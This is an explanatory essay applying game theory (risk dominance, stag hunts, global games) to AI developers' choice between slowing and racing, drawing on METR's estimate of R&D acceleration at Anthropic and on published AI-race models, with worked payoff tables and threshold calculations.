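# Risk dominance and the cost of being the lone developer to slow down

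## The choice between slowing and racing, and the game theory it needs

Companies that build the most capable AI systems now use them for part of the research behind the next ones. This could create a feedback loop, in which better models speed up research and so lead to even better models sooner. Many people in the field worry that progress would then outpace the work of making the systems safe. A developer that sees signs of such a speed-up can *slow* (hold back its frontier development for a time) or *race* (continue at full speed).

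The choice is hard because its result depends on what the other developers do. Suppose a company would gladly slow down if its rivals did too. If it slows and they race, it may lose customers, staff and investors, and another laboratory may still bring about the danger it hoped to avoid. It has to decide before it knows what they will do, and it cannot be sure how strong the speed-up is. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and some companies did pause part of their work that year. Supporting a joint slowdown is easy, however,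 and does not show what each company would do if it had to go first.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. One of its tools, the *global game*, applies to situations like this. Under certain conditions, it yields a single level of acceleration above which it is rational to slow and below which it is rational to race. That level depends on how much worse it is to slow alone than to race alone.

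### What acceleration means and how METR estimated it

The *acceleration level*, θ, is how many times faster AI progress runs because AI does part of the research. At θ = 1, there is no speed-up. At θ = 2, a developer makes in one year the progress that would otherwise take two.

Nobody can measure θ directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a detailed attempt to estimate something close to it for one company. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power,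 headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true value were closer to 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the main findings at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors).

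The public part of the case rests largely on benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines a model's results on many tests into one number, and Anthropic keeps its own version, which also covers models it has not released. METR found that Anthropic's scores on the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of doing the analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

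A faster pace alone does not measure θ, because something other than AI might have caused it. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train a model. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, a doubled pace corresponds to an acceleration level of roughly 1.8. Both the 80% and the doubling are uncertain, so this figure is not precise to the decimal.

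The estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. The estimate would understate near-term progress if automating more of the research sped it up further. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it had little confidence in this finding.

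Researchers report far larger gains when asked directly. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, as The Indian Express notes. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and its earlier work had found that developers' own estimates could be quite unreliable. In a May post, METR (2026) similarly noted that survey respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. In METR's controlled study in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer over tasks when they used AI. When METR (2026) updated that study in February, the original developers who took part again needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true speed-up could be much higher among the people and tasks missing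 from the experiment.

Even a correct figure for one person's speed-up would overstate θ, because research needs labour and also computing power, which AI help does not by itself increase. In a July note from METR (2026), a staff member guessed that overall research and development would double in speed only when individual researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others a way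 to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August and judged that the public one understated how much the company's AI development had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A rival who read only the public report would therefore have formed a lower estimate of the acceleration than Anthropic's own staff. Each developer knows its own laboratory well and the others' poorly, which will matter in the game theory that follows.

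### Payoff tables, best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

A *payoff table* lists what each player gets from every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that stands for how good the outcome is for that player. In the best-known example, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Counting years in prison as losses, and putting the first suspect's payoff first in each cell, gives this table:

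| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| **First confesses** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

A player's *best response* is the action with the highest payoff for that player, given what the other player does. If the second suspect stays silent, the first gets no prison time by confessing, instead of one year. If the second confesses, the first gets five years by confessing, instead of ten. Confessing is the best response in both cases, which makes it a *dominant* action.

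A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of actions in which neither player can gain by changing their own action alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both to confess. Both would prefer the outcome in which both stay silent, but that is not an equilibrium because each would gain by confessing instead. Game theorists call any game with this structure a *prisoner's dilemma*.

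If AI developers were in a prisoner's dilemma, trusting each other would not get them to slow down. A company certain that its rival was about to slow would still prefer to race and take the lead. Only something that changed the payoffs, such as a binding agreement with penalties, would alter its choice. The company described at the start, by contrast, would slow if it expected the others to.

### The stag hunt and its two equilibria

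The stag hunt, named after a story told by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, fits that company better. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it. Either can instead catch a hare alone. Let half a stag be worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3, and catching nothing 0.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

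Each hunter's best response now depends on what the other does. If the second hunter goes for the stag, the first gets 4 by joining and 3 by hunting hare. If the second goes for a hare, the first gets 3 by doing the same and 0 by hunting stag. Both hunting stag is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Economists call the hunters' actions *strategic complements* because hunting stag becomes more attractive when the other hunter does it.

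Each equilibrium sustains itself. Hunters who expect cooperation cooperate, hunters who expect defection defect, and either way their expectations prove correct. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that when two sets of beliefs are both consistent and both borne out by events, the analyst can't tell which will prevail without an explanation of where the beliefs came from. Bank runs are one of their main examples. Depositors who expect a run withdraw their money and so cause one, although all of them would be better off if everybody stayed calm.

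### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten studied how to choose between equilibria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, and two of their ideas matter here. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it. In the stag hunt above, the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium because each hunter gets 4 instead of 3.

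*Risk dominance* concerns how much a player stands to lose if the other does something unexpected. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a uniform belief, meaning the belief that the other player is equally likely to take either action (Yildiz, *Global Games*, MIT lecture slides). A hunter with that belief expects (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so hunting hare is risk-dominant, even though both hunters would be better off if both hunted stag.

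If the other hunter hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag brings 4*p* on average, which beats the certain 3 from hunting hare only when *p* is above three-quarters. An action that needs better than even odds to be worthwhile is not risk-dominant, so this calculation gives the same result.

Suppose a hunter who goes after the stag alone finds mushrooms worth 2.5 instead of coming home with nothing, while joint success is still worth 4 and the hare 3. If the other hunter is equally likely to choose stag or hare, hunting stag now brings an average of (4 + 2.5) / 2 = 3.25, which is more than 3, so it has become risk-dominant. A hunter now needs to be only one-third confident that the other will hunt stag, down from three-quarters. For developers, the corresponding number is the payoff from slowing while the rival races, and it can determine whether slowing is risk-dominant even if everyone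 agrees on how good a joint slowdown would be.

A hunter need not assume even odds. Two old friends who have hunted together for years would not, and for them the stag may be the obvious choice. Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance in their 1988 theory when the two conflicted. On its own, risk dominance is a sensible rule of thumb for someone who knows nothing about the other player, but using it as a prediction requires a further argument.

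### What a global game adds

Global games supply such an argument. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme first studied them in 1993, and Morris and Shin begin with one of their examples, in which two people each decide whether to invest in a project. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays *r* if the other person also invests and *r* − 1 if not.

| Payoff to one player | Other invests | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
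| **Invest** | *r* | *r* − 1 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |

If both players know *r* exactly, each does best to invest when *r* is above 1 and to stay out when it is below 0, whatever the other does. These ranges are called *dominance regions*. Between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt. At *r* = 0.7, for instance, each player gets 0.7 if both invest, but a lone investor loses 0.3, so both investing and both staying out are equilibria.

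A global game changes only the assumption that both players see *r* exactly. Each instead sees a private estimate with a small, independent random error. The game then has one equilibrium instead of two. In it, each player invests if their own estimate is above ½ and stays out if it is below. This holds however small the errors are, as long as they are not zero.

The reason is a chain of doubt that starts in the dominance regions. A player whose estimate is barely above 0 knows that the other's may well be below 0, in which case the other will certainly stay out. Investing is then a bad bet, so this player stays out too. A player with a slightly higher estimate stays out for the same reason. An opposite chain runs down from the region above 1, where everybody invests, and the two meet at ½. Morris and Shin note that van Damme connected this reasoning with Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise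 attacks, in which a small doubt about the other side is enough to change what both sides do.

The risk-dominant choice also switches from staying out to investing at the meeting point. If the other player is equally likely to invest or stay out, investing has an expected payoff of *r* − ½, which is positive exactly when *r* is above ½. A player whose estimate falls on the cutoff thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and therefore that the other player is equally likely to invest or stay out. The even odds that looked arbitrary in the stag hunt now follow from the players' information.

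For AI developers, slowing replaces investing and the acceleration level replaces *r*. The argument then requires both dominance regions. It is easy to imagine acceleration so weak that every developer would race. It is much less clear whether any acceleration is strong enough to make a developer slow even when its rivals race, particularly a developer that believes its own restraint would not prevent the catastrophe. Without that upper region, the chain of reasoning from below would still establish racing at low levels of acceleration, but nothing would guarantee slowing at high ones.

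The argument also needs private estimates to be precise enough relative to what all the players know. Yildiz considers a version where the players also share some public information about the state. When that information is precise enough compared with the private errors, the cutoff shifts with it, and past a certain point there is again more than one equilibrium. METR's published figure is public information of this kind, but it is imprecise, since the true value might be 1.3 or 3, and each company also has internal data that its rivals have never seen. Developers therefore seem closer to the case with a single equilibrium, though a precise public measurement of acceleration could change that.

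## Writing down the payoffs

A developer deciding whether to slow or race faces four possible outcomes: both developers slow, it slows alone, it races alone, or both race. Even rough payoffs for these outcomes determine which kind of game the developers are playing. Published models of AI races differ most in the payoff they assign to the developer that slows alone.

### The parts of the table

Measure every payoff as a percentage of what the developer is worth today. A payoff of 0 means that it keeps its present value, and −28 means that it expects to lose 28% of it. The table needs these quantities:

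- *c*, the cost of delay: the revenue and progress a developer gives up by holding back, even if its rival does the same.
- *m* and *g*, lost market position: what a lone slower loses to its rival in customers, staff and standing (*m*), and what a lone racer gains (*g*). The two need not match, since some of what the slower loses may go to nobody.
- *k*, investor pressure: the loss that shareholders, lenders or funders impose on a developer that slows.
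- *D*, catastrophe severity: the loss a developer counts if AI development ends in disaster.
- *p*₁ and *p*₂: the chance of that disaster when one developer races and when both do.

The game is symmetric, so one developer's payoffs are enough:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | −c | −c − m − k − p₁·D |
| **Race** | g − p₁·D | −p₂·D |

The term *p*₁·*D* is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by its size. It appears for both the lone slower and the lone racer, because a catastrophe would strike both. Investor pressure appears only for the lone slower, on the assumption that investors punish a pause mainly by moving their money to a faster developer. The chance of catastrophe is set to zero when both developers slow. A background risk that doesn't depend on their choices would lower all four payoffs equally, so it would not affect how they compare.

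The base example uses *c* = 2, *g* = 6, *m* = 10, *k* = 4 and *D* = 100, so the developer counts a catastrophe as the loss of its own entire value and nothing more. The chance of catastrophe rises with the acceleration level θ. It is *p*₂ = 0.04(θ − 1) if both developers race and *p*₁ = *p*₂/2 if only one does, so each additional unit of acceleration adds four percentage points of risk in the first case and two in the second. These values are illustrative, and the calculations based on them here do not come from a published source.

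At θ = 7, the chance of catastrophe is 24% if both developers race and 12% if only one does. If one slows and the other races, the one that slows expects to lose 2 + 10 + 4 + 12 = 28, while the one that races gains 6 and expects to lose 12.

| θ = 7 | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | −2 | −28 |
| **Race** | −6 | −24 |

A developer does 4 points better by matching its rival, whether the rival slows (−2 for slowing against −6 for racing) or races (−24 for racing against −28 for slowing). Both developers slowing and both racing are therefore equilibria, as in the stag hunt. A developer that deviates alone loses the same amount from either equilibrium, so the threshold in this example is θ* = 7.

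The payoff gap, the payoff from racing alone minus the payoff from slowing alone, is −6 − (−28) = 22. It equals *g* + *c* + *m* + *k*. The catastrophe does not affect the gap because the lone racer and the lone slower run the same 12% risk, so the gap is 22 at every acceleration level. The joint gain, the payoff when both slow minus the payoff when both race, is also 22 at θ = 7, but it grows by 4 points with each unit of acceleration.

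The developers' game differs from the textbook stag hunt in that the payoff from racing, the cautious choice, depends on what the rival does. In the version that van Damme and Carlsson (1993) analysed in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, hunting hare pays a fixed amount whatever the others do. Racing pays −6 if the rival slows and −24 if the rival races, so a developer that has already decided to race still gains 18 points if it can get its rival to slow. It therefore has a reason to argue for a joint slowdown whether or not it means to take part, while a hare hunter gains nothing by sending the other hunter after the stag.

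Adding the parts also slightly overstates the loss to a developer that slows down alone. Once it has lost 16% of its value, a catastrophe can destroy only the remaining 84%, so its payoff at θ = 7 would be about −26 instead of −28. The simple sum is easier to follow, and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each input.

### How the game changes with acceleration

Three comparisons determine what kind of game the table describes. A developer prefers to slow alongside a slowing rival if *p*₁·*D* is greater than *g* + *c*, and prefers to slow against a racing rival if (*p*₂ − *p*₁)·*D* is greater than *c* + *m* + *k*. Both developers are better off slowing together than racing together if *p*₂·*D* is greater than *c*. In the base example, the joint slowdown becomes worthwhile at θ = 1.5, and slowing becomes the best response to a slowing rival at θ = 5 and to a racing rival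 at θ = 9.

| θ | Risk if both race | Both slow | Slow alone | Race alone | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −2 | −16 | 6 | 0 | Racing dominant, and better for both |
| 3 | 8% | −2 | −20 | 2 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7 | 24% | −2 | −28 | −6 | −24 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 36% | −2 | −34 | −12 | −36 | Slowing dominant |

Below 1.5 there is no dilemma because the developers race and are right to do so. Between 1.5 and 5 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and between 5 and 9 they are in a stag hunt. Above 9 a developer slows even if it expects to be the only one, because its own racing would add more than 16 points to the expected loss from catastrophe, while by slowing alone it loses 16 points through delay, weaker market position and investor pressure.

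METR's estimate for Anthropic implies an acceleration level of about 1.8, which would fall just inside the prisoner's dilemma. That result depends heavily on *D*. A developer that counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than five times its own value, because it gave weight to harm beyond the company, would already be in a stag hunt at 1.8.

The stag-hunt range exists in this example only because a lone slower loses more (*m* + *k* = 14) than a lone racer gains (*g* = 6). If *g* rose to 14, the range would disappear, and the game would pass straight from prisoner's dilemma to dominant slowing at θ = 9. If *g* were 20, then at θ = 10 each developer would want to race if its rival slowed and slow if its rival raced. Slowing would no longer be a strategic complement, and the global-game argument would not apply in its usual form. So *m* and *k* determine how much a developer loses by slowing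 alone, and their sum must also exceed *g* for the usual argument to apply.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Writers on AI races have argued for years about which of the two games fits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute as it concerns states. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that each country does best by continuing development, whatever the others do. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, and separately Robin Young, reply that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, because racing raises the risks of war and of losing control of AI so much that it makes sense to hold back if others do too.

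Each side is making a claim about magnitudes. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if a lone racer's gain outweighs the danger it creates for itself, and a stag hunt if the danger is larger. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation reached this conclusion from a model in which two players choose before the race begins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) summarises their result by saying that the prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game once the cost of misalignment risk exceeds the first-mover advantage. The condition at θ = 5 in the base example is nearly the same, but it also counts the cost of delay on the racer's side. The same switch occurs in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms each develop their technology until they decide to stop for good. If risk is low relative to the profit from going further,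 a firm continues whatever its rival does, but if risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops.

Public statements by developers do not settle whether they face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all competitors would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Both answers fit either game equally well, because they don't show whether a company would also stop once its rivals had. At θ = 3 in the base example, a developer prefers a joint slowdown (−2) to a joint race (−8) and would sincerely advocate it, but it would get 2 by racing once its rival had slowed.

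Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes the strongest claim on the prisoner's-dilemma side, that racing dominates in AI development and universal acceleration is therefore the only equilibrium. Dasdan argues that a developer that accelerates may capture the whole market if its competitors hold back, while one that holds back becomes obsolete if they accelerate. Neither case includes the cost of catastrophe. Dasdan adds that cost only when arguing that everybody would be better off if everybody held back, and makes it so large that winning the race has a negative expected value even for the winner.

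The two steps are inconsistent. If even the winner expects to lose by racing, a developer whose rivals have all stopped would do better to stop as well, so racing no longer dominates. Both of Dasdan's conditions can hold at once, but only over a limited range of θ, from 1.5 to 5 in the base example. At θ = 7, a joint slowdown beats a joint race by a wide margin, and a developer whose rival slows gets −6 by racing and −2 by slowing too.

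Dasdan anticipates part of this objection by conceding that developers may discount catastrophic risk. For any that discount it heavily enough, the prisoner's dilemma returns. With *D* = 20 instead of 100, racing alone at θ = 7 yields 3.6, compared with −2 for slowing together. But this defence covers only developers that give the catastrophe little weight. Dasdan assumes the prisoner's-dilemma ordering and leaves a full set of AI payoffs to later work, so the paper has no figures to show how little weight that must be. The list of historical cases has a similar weakness. Dasdan counts bank runs among the situations in which defection dominates, but explains that depositors gain by withdrawing if others might withdraw. Withdrawing is therefore not dominant, because it is the better choice only if others withdraw too.

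### Slowing as a lower chance of winning

The oldest formal treatment of the question, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has no separate penalty for being the only one to slow. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team that takes more care than its rivals is therefore less likely to win, which gives every team a reason to cut safety and encourages the others to cut theirs. Every team's payoff is 0 after a disaster. If the payoff for losing the race is also 0, a team that expects to lose has nothing to fear from a disaster, and no disaster, however large, can be worse than losing. In the base example, by contrast, losing market position and investors lowers a developer's payoff by 14, and a catastrophe lowers it by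 100.

Roussel and colleagues keep the idea of a contest and drop that ceiling. Two states each choose to pause or to race. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and an uncontrolled superintelligence harms both states by *C*, which may be greater than 1. Catastrophe cannot happen if the winner paused and has a 15% chance if the winner raced, a figure the researchers base on expert surveys. Racing also speeds up development. If the two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology (σ = 0.1), a state that pauses alone reduces its chance of winning from 50% to about 18%. That 32-point fall is the only disadvantage of slowing alone in the model, which has no investors or customers. When *W* = 1, a state that loses the race safely gets a payoff of 0.

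Their formulas give the catastrophe cost above which a state pauses, both against a pausing rival and against a racing one. For two equal states, they work out as follows:

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | Pauses if the rival pauses, above *C* = | Pauses even if the rival races, above *C* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds the game is a stag hunt. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good before a joint pause can hold, and almost nine times as bad before a state would pause alone. A smaller prize for winning lowers both thresholds. In the base table, lowering both requires a smaller *g* and a smaller *m*, because *g* affects only the threshold against a slowing rival and *m* only the one against a racing rival. Greater uncertainty lowers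 the threshold for pausing alone much more, from 8.9 to 2.2, because speed improves the odds of winning less when luck plays a larger part. This sensitivity to a parameter that nobody can observe weakens any claim about which side of a threshold the current race falls on.

The moratorium model, unlike a symmetric table, also covers unequal rivals. If one state has a small lead, equal to σ, the stag-hunt range narrows from 1.6–8.9 to roughly 2.8–4.3, because the leader will pause alone at a much lower *C* and the laggard needs a higher *C* even to join a pause. If the lead is twice as large and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard races to catch up, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". For companies, this suggests that *m* depends on a developer's lead, and that a developer well ahead of its rivals loses less by slowing first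 than one level with them.

### Disasters that strike only the racer

In another family of models, a disaster harms only the developer who caused it. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), safe developers spend resources on precautions, while unsafe ones skip them and move faster but risk disaster. The researchers use risk dominance to test which conduct spreads through a population of developers.

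In a simple model where each developer bears its own risk, two developers race for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, they share the prize and get 50 each. A careless developer always beats a careful one, but loses everything with probability *q*. Against a careful rival, a careless developer expects 100(1 − *q*), so care is better once *q* exceeds one-half. Against a careless rival, a careful developer gets nothing and a careless one expects 50(1 − *q*). Care becomes risk-dominant when *q* exceeds two-thirds, but being the only careful developer is still worse than being careless too, unless disaster is certain.

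That conclusion follows because a disaster in this race harms only the developer that causes it, so restraint protects a careful developer only from its own disaster. Against a careless rival, even that protection has no value, because the careful developer loses the race and has no prize to protect. Private risk of this kind describes a failed product or a ruinous lawsuit reasonably well, but not a catastrophe that also harms the developer that held back. The supplement to the paper by Han and colleagues therefore compares personal with collective risk.

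The same assumption carries over into a game that researchers have since used in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each company earns 1 per round if both develop safely and 2 if both develop unsafely. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its safe rival earns 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering "Deadlock", and it matches the lowest range of the base example, where racing is dominant and better for both. A dilemma arises only because each company's unsafe choices add to its own risk. If that risk can rise above about 13%, two companies that always play safe expect more in total than two that never do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same game, and there too a company that fails its risk draw loses only its own winnings.

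Restraint looks worse under these payoffs than in the base example. Developing safely together halves each round's income, a far larger cost of delay than the 2% assumed above, and a company that races imposes no risk on its rival. Results from this game are therefore better evidence of how people respond to falling behind than of whether the risk of a shared catastrophe would restrain them.

### How much risk one racer creates

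Even if everyone agrees that a catastrophe would be shared, the value of slowing alone depends on how much it reduces the risk. The base example sets *p*₁ at half of *p*₂. This fits a case where each racer adds its own, roughly separate chance of an accident, so one developer slowing down removes about half the danger.

In the moratorium model, one state's restraint reduces the risk much less. For two equal states with σ = 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 12% if one races and 15% if both do, a ratio of 0.82 rather than one-half. The risk falls so little because the lone racer usually wins, and its system may then go wrong.

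Tan goes to the other extreme, with a model in which two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across all cognitive tasks. Whichever player deploys first, the catastrophe risk falls equally on both. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same whether a player deploys first or lets the rival do so, and it cancels out of the comparison. Suppose the prize is worth 25, deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 80%, and a catastrophe costs 100. Deploying has an expected payoff of 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and letting the rival deploy has an expected payoff of −20. The player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, and it would still deploy if a catastrophe cost 1,000. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

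Tan's arithmetic is right for comparing racing alone with slowing alone, and *D* drops out of the payoff gap in the base example for the same reason. But a developer controls only its own move, so it must compare slowing with racing while holding its rival's move fixed. In that comparison, the catastrophe cancels only if the developer's own choice leaves the risk unchanged. Tan justifies this assumption by treating the rival's acceleration as a given once the race is under way. Even so, safety improves with research time in Tan's own model, so the risk would fall if both players waited, a possibility the deployment decision leaves out.

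Tan adds a second effect to the base example, which arises when a developer believes its own racing is safer than its rival's. Suppose that at θ = 7 it expects a 10% risk of catastrophe if it races alone and 14% if its rival does. Racing alone then pays −4, slowing alone pays −30, and the payoff gap grows from 22 to 26. The larger *D* is, the more this belief widens the gap. Developers that fear a catastrophe most and trust their rivals least can therefore have the strongest reason not to slow alone.

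Putting these assumptions about risk into the base example, with everything else unchanged, moves the boundaries between the games a long way:

| *p*₁ as a share of *p*₂ | Racing dominant below θ = | Slowing dominant above θ = |
|---|---|---|
| One-half (base example) | 5 | 9 |
| 0.82 (as in Roussel and colleagues) | 3.4 | 22.9 |
| 1 (as in Tan) | 3 | never |

When a lone racer creates more of the danger, a developer is quicker to join a slowdown but much slower to begin one. At a ratio of 0.82, a developer slows alone only when the chance of catastrophe with two racers reaches 88%. At a ratio of 1, it never slows alone, so the upper dominance region that the global-game argument needs disappears.

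Racing and a safe pace can both be equilibria even when one racer creates as much risk as two. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models danger as depending only on how far the more advanced of two firms has outrun a safety benchmark that rises at a steady rate. When the firms are level, one firm racing alone therefore creates the same risk as both racing. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and a safe pace both are, and at high risk, universal racing is not an equilibrium. The middle range exists only because a rival's progress cuts into a firm's profits.

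At high risk, a firm that is ahead can gain by slowing alone, because the leader sets the level of danger and can hold it down until its rival catches up. In one of the paper's examples the risk is 0.9, inside a middle range that runs from 0.5 to 1. A leader that slows until its rival draws level, and then has to race anyway, gets 0.3396 in the model's units, against 0.3448 from racing throughout, so it races. Slowing first lowers its payoff by about 1.5% here, but raises it when the risk is above 1. If a developer has no lead and its rival will not stop, slowing down adds no safety.

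## Finding the threshold for two developers

When θ is between 5 and 9 in the base example, a developer cannot tell from the payoff table alone whether to expect both to slow or both to race. A global game predicts which will happen, and with two developers its threshold follows from a short formula in the quantities already defined.

### The 1993 theorem

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) derive the result in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. They consider games with two players and two actions in which the payoffs depend on an unknown state that each player observes with a small error. They then apply *iterated elimination of dominated strategies*, which means crossing out every plan that would be a mistake whatever the rival did, then every plan that would be a mistake against a rival who avoids the plans already crossed out, and so on. As the errors shrink towards zero, the only plan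 left is to play the risk-dominant equilibrium.

In his MIT lecture slides, Yildiz requires that payoffs change smoothly with the state, that the players regard every state in the range as possible, and that the errors be independent of the state. Under these conditions, an action is the only reasonable one at a given state if a continuous path leads from that state to one where the action is dominant, and the action is risk-dominant all along the path. In the base example, the state is a single number, so the path is a stretch of the scale. Slowing is risk-dominant above 7 and dominant above 9, so a path runs from any level above 7 into the upper dominance region. Racing is risk-dominant below 7 and dominant below 5, so a path runs from any level below 7 into the lower dominance region.

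The threshold doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or on what the players believed beforehand. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson add that this holds only if the players' initial uncertainty is wide enough to include states in which an action is dominant. With more than two players, the threshold can depend on the error distribution or prior beliefs.

The investment example from the beginning has the same structure as the developers' game. There, investing gains a player *r* − 1 + *q* compared with staying out, where *q* is the chance that the other player invests. For the developers, start with a rival that races. Slowing costs 16 points in delay, market position and investor pressure, and it removes half of the catastrophe risk, which is worth 2(θ − 1) points. The net gain is 2θ − 18. If the rival slows, the gain is 2θ − 10, which is 8 points more. When the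 rival slows with probability *q*, therefore:

gain from slowing = 2θ − 18 + 8*q*

Dividing by 8 gives the investment example again, with *r* = (θ − 5)/4. The boundaries *r* = 0 and *r* = 1 correspond to θ = 5 and θ = 9, and the cutoff *r* = ½ corresponds to θ = 7.

### Eliminating actions round by round

Suppose each developer's private signal equals the true acceleration level plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that neither developer considers any level more likely than another before seeing its own data. A developer with a signal of 8.5 then expects both the true level and the rival's signal to be around 8.5. It is less certain about the rival's signal, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4 rather than 1, because both signals contain errors.

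A developer with a signal above 9 slows whatever the rival does. At 8.5, slowing against a rival that is sure to race would lose 1 point. But the rival's signal has a 36% chance of being above 9, in which case the rival slows. That chance adds 8 × 0.36 = 2.9 points on average, so slowing at 8.5 gains 1.9 points even if the rival races at every signal below 9. The same calculation gives a positive gain at every signal down to 8.02. Both developers can work this out, so each knows that the other slows above 8.02, which makes slowing worthwhile at still lower signals.

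Elimination also runs upwards from 5, as it did from 0 in the investment example. The two cutoffs move as follows:

| Round | Slow for certain above | Race for certain below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 8.02 | 5.98 |
| 3 | 7.54 | 6.46 |
| 4 | 7.28 | 6.72 |
| 5 | 7.15 | 6.85 |
| 6 | 7.08 | 6.92 |

Each round closes a little less than half of the remaining distance to 7. The process can stop only at 7 because, as in the investment example, a developer whose signal falls exactly on a shared cutoff thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will slow down, and 2θ − 18 + 4 is zero only at θ = 7.

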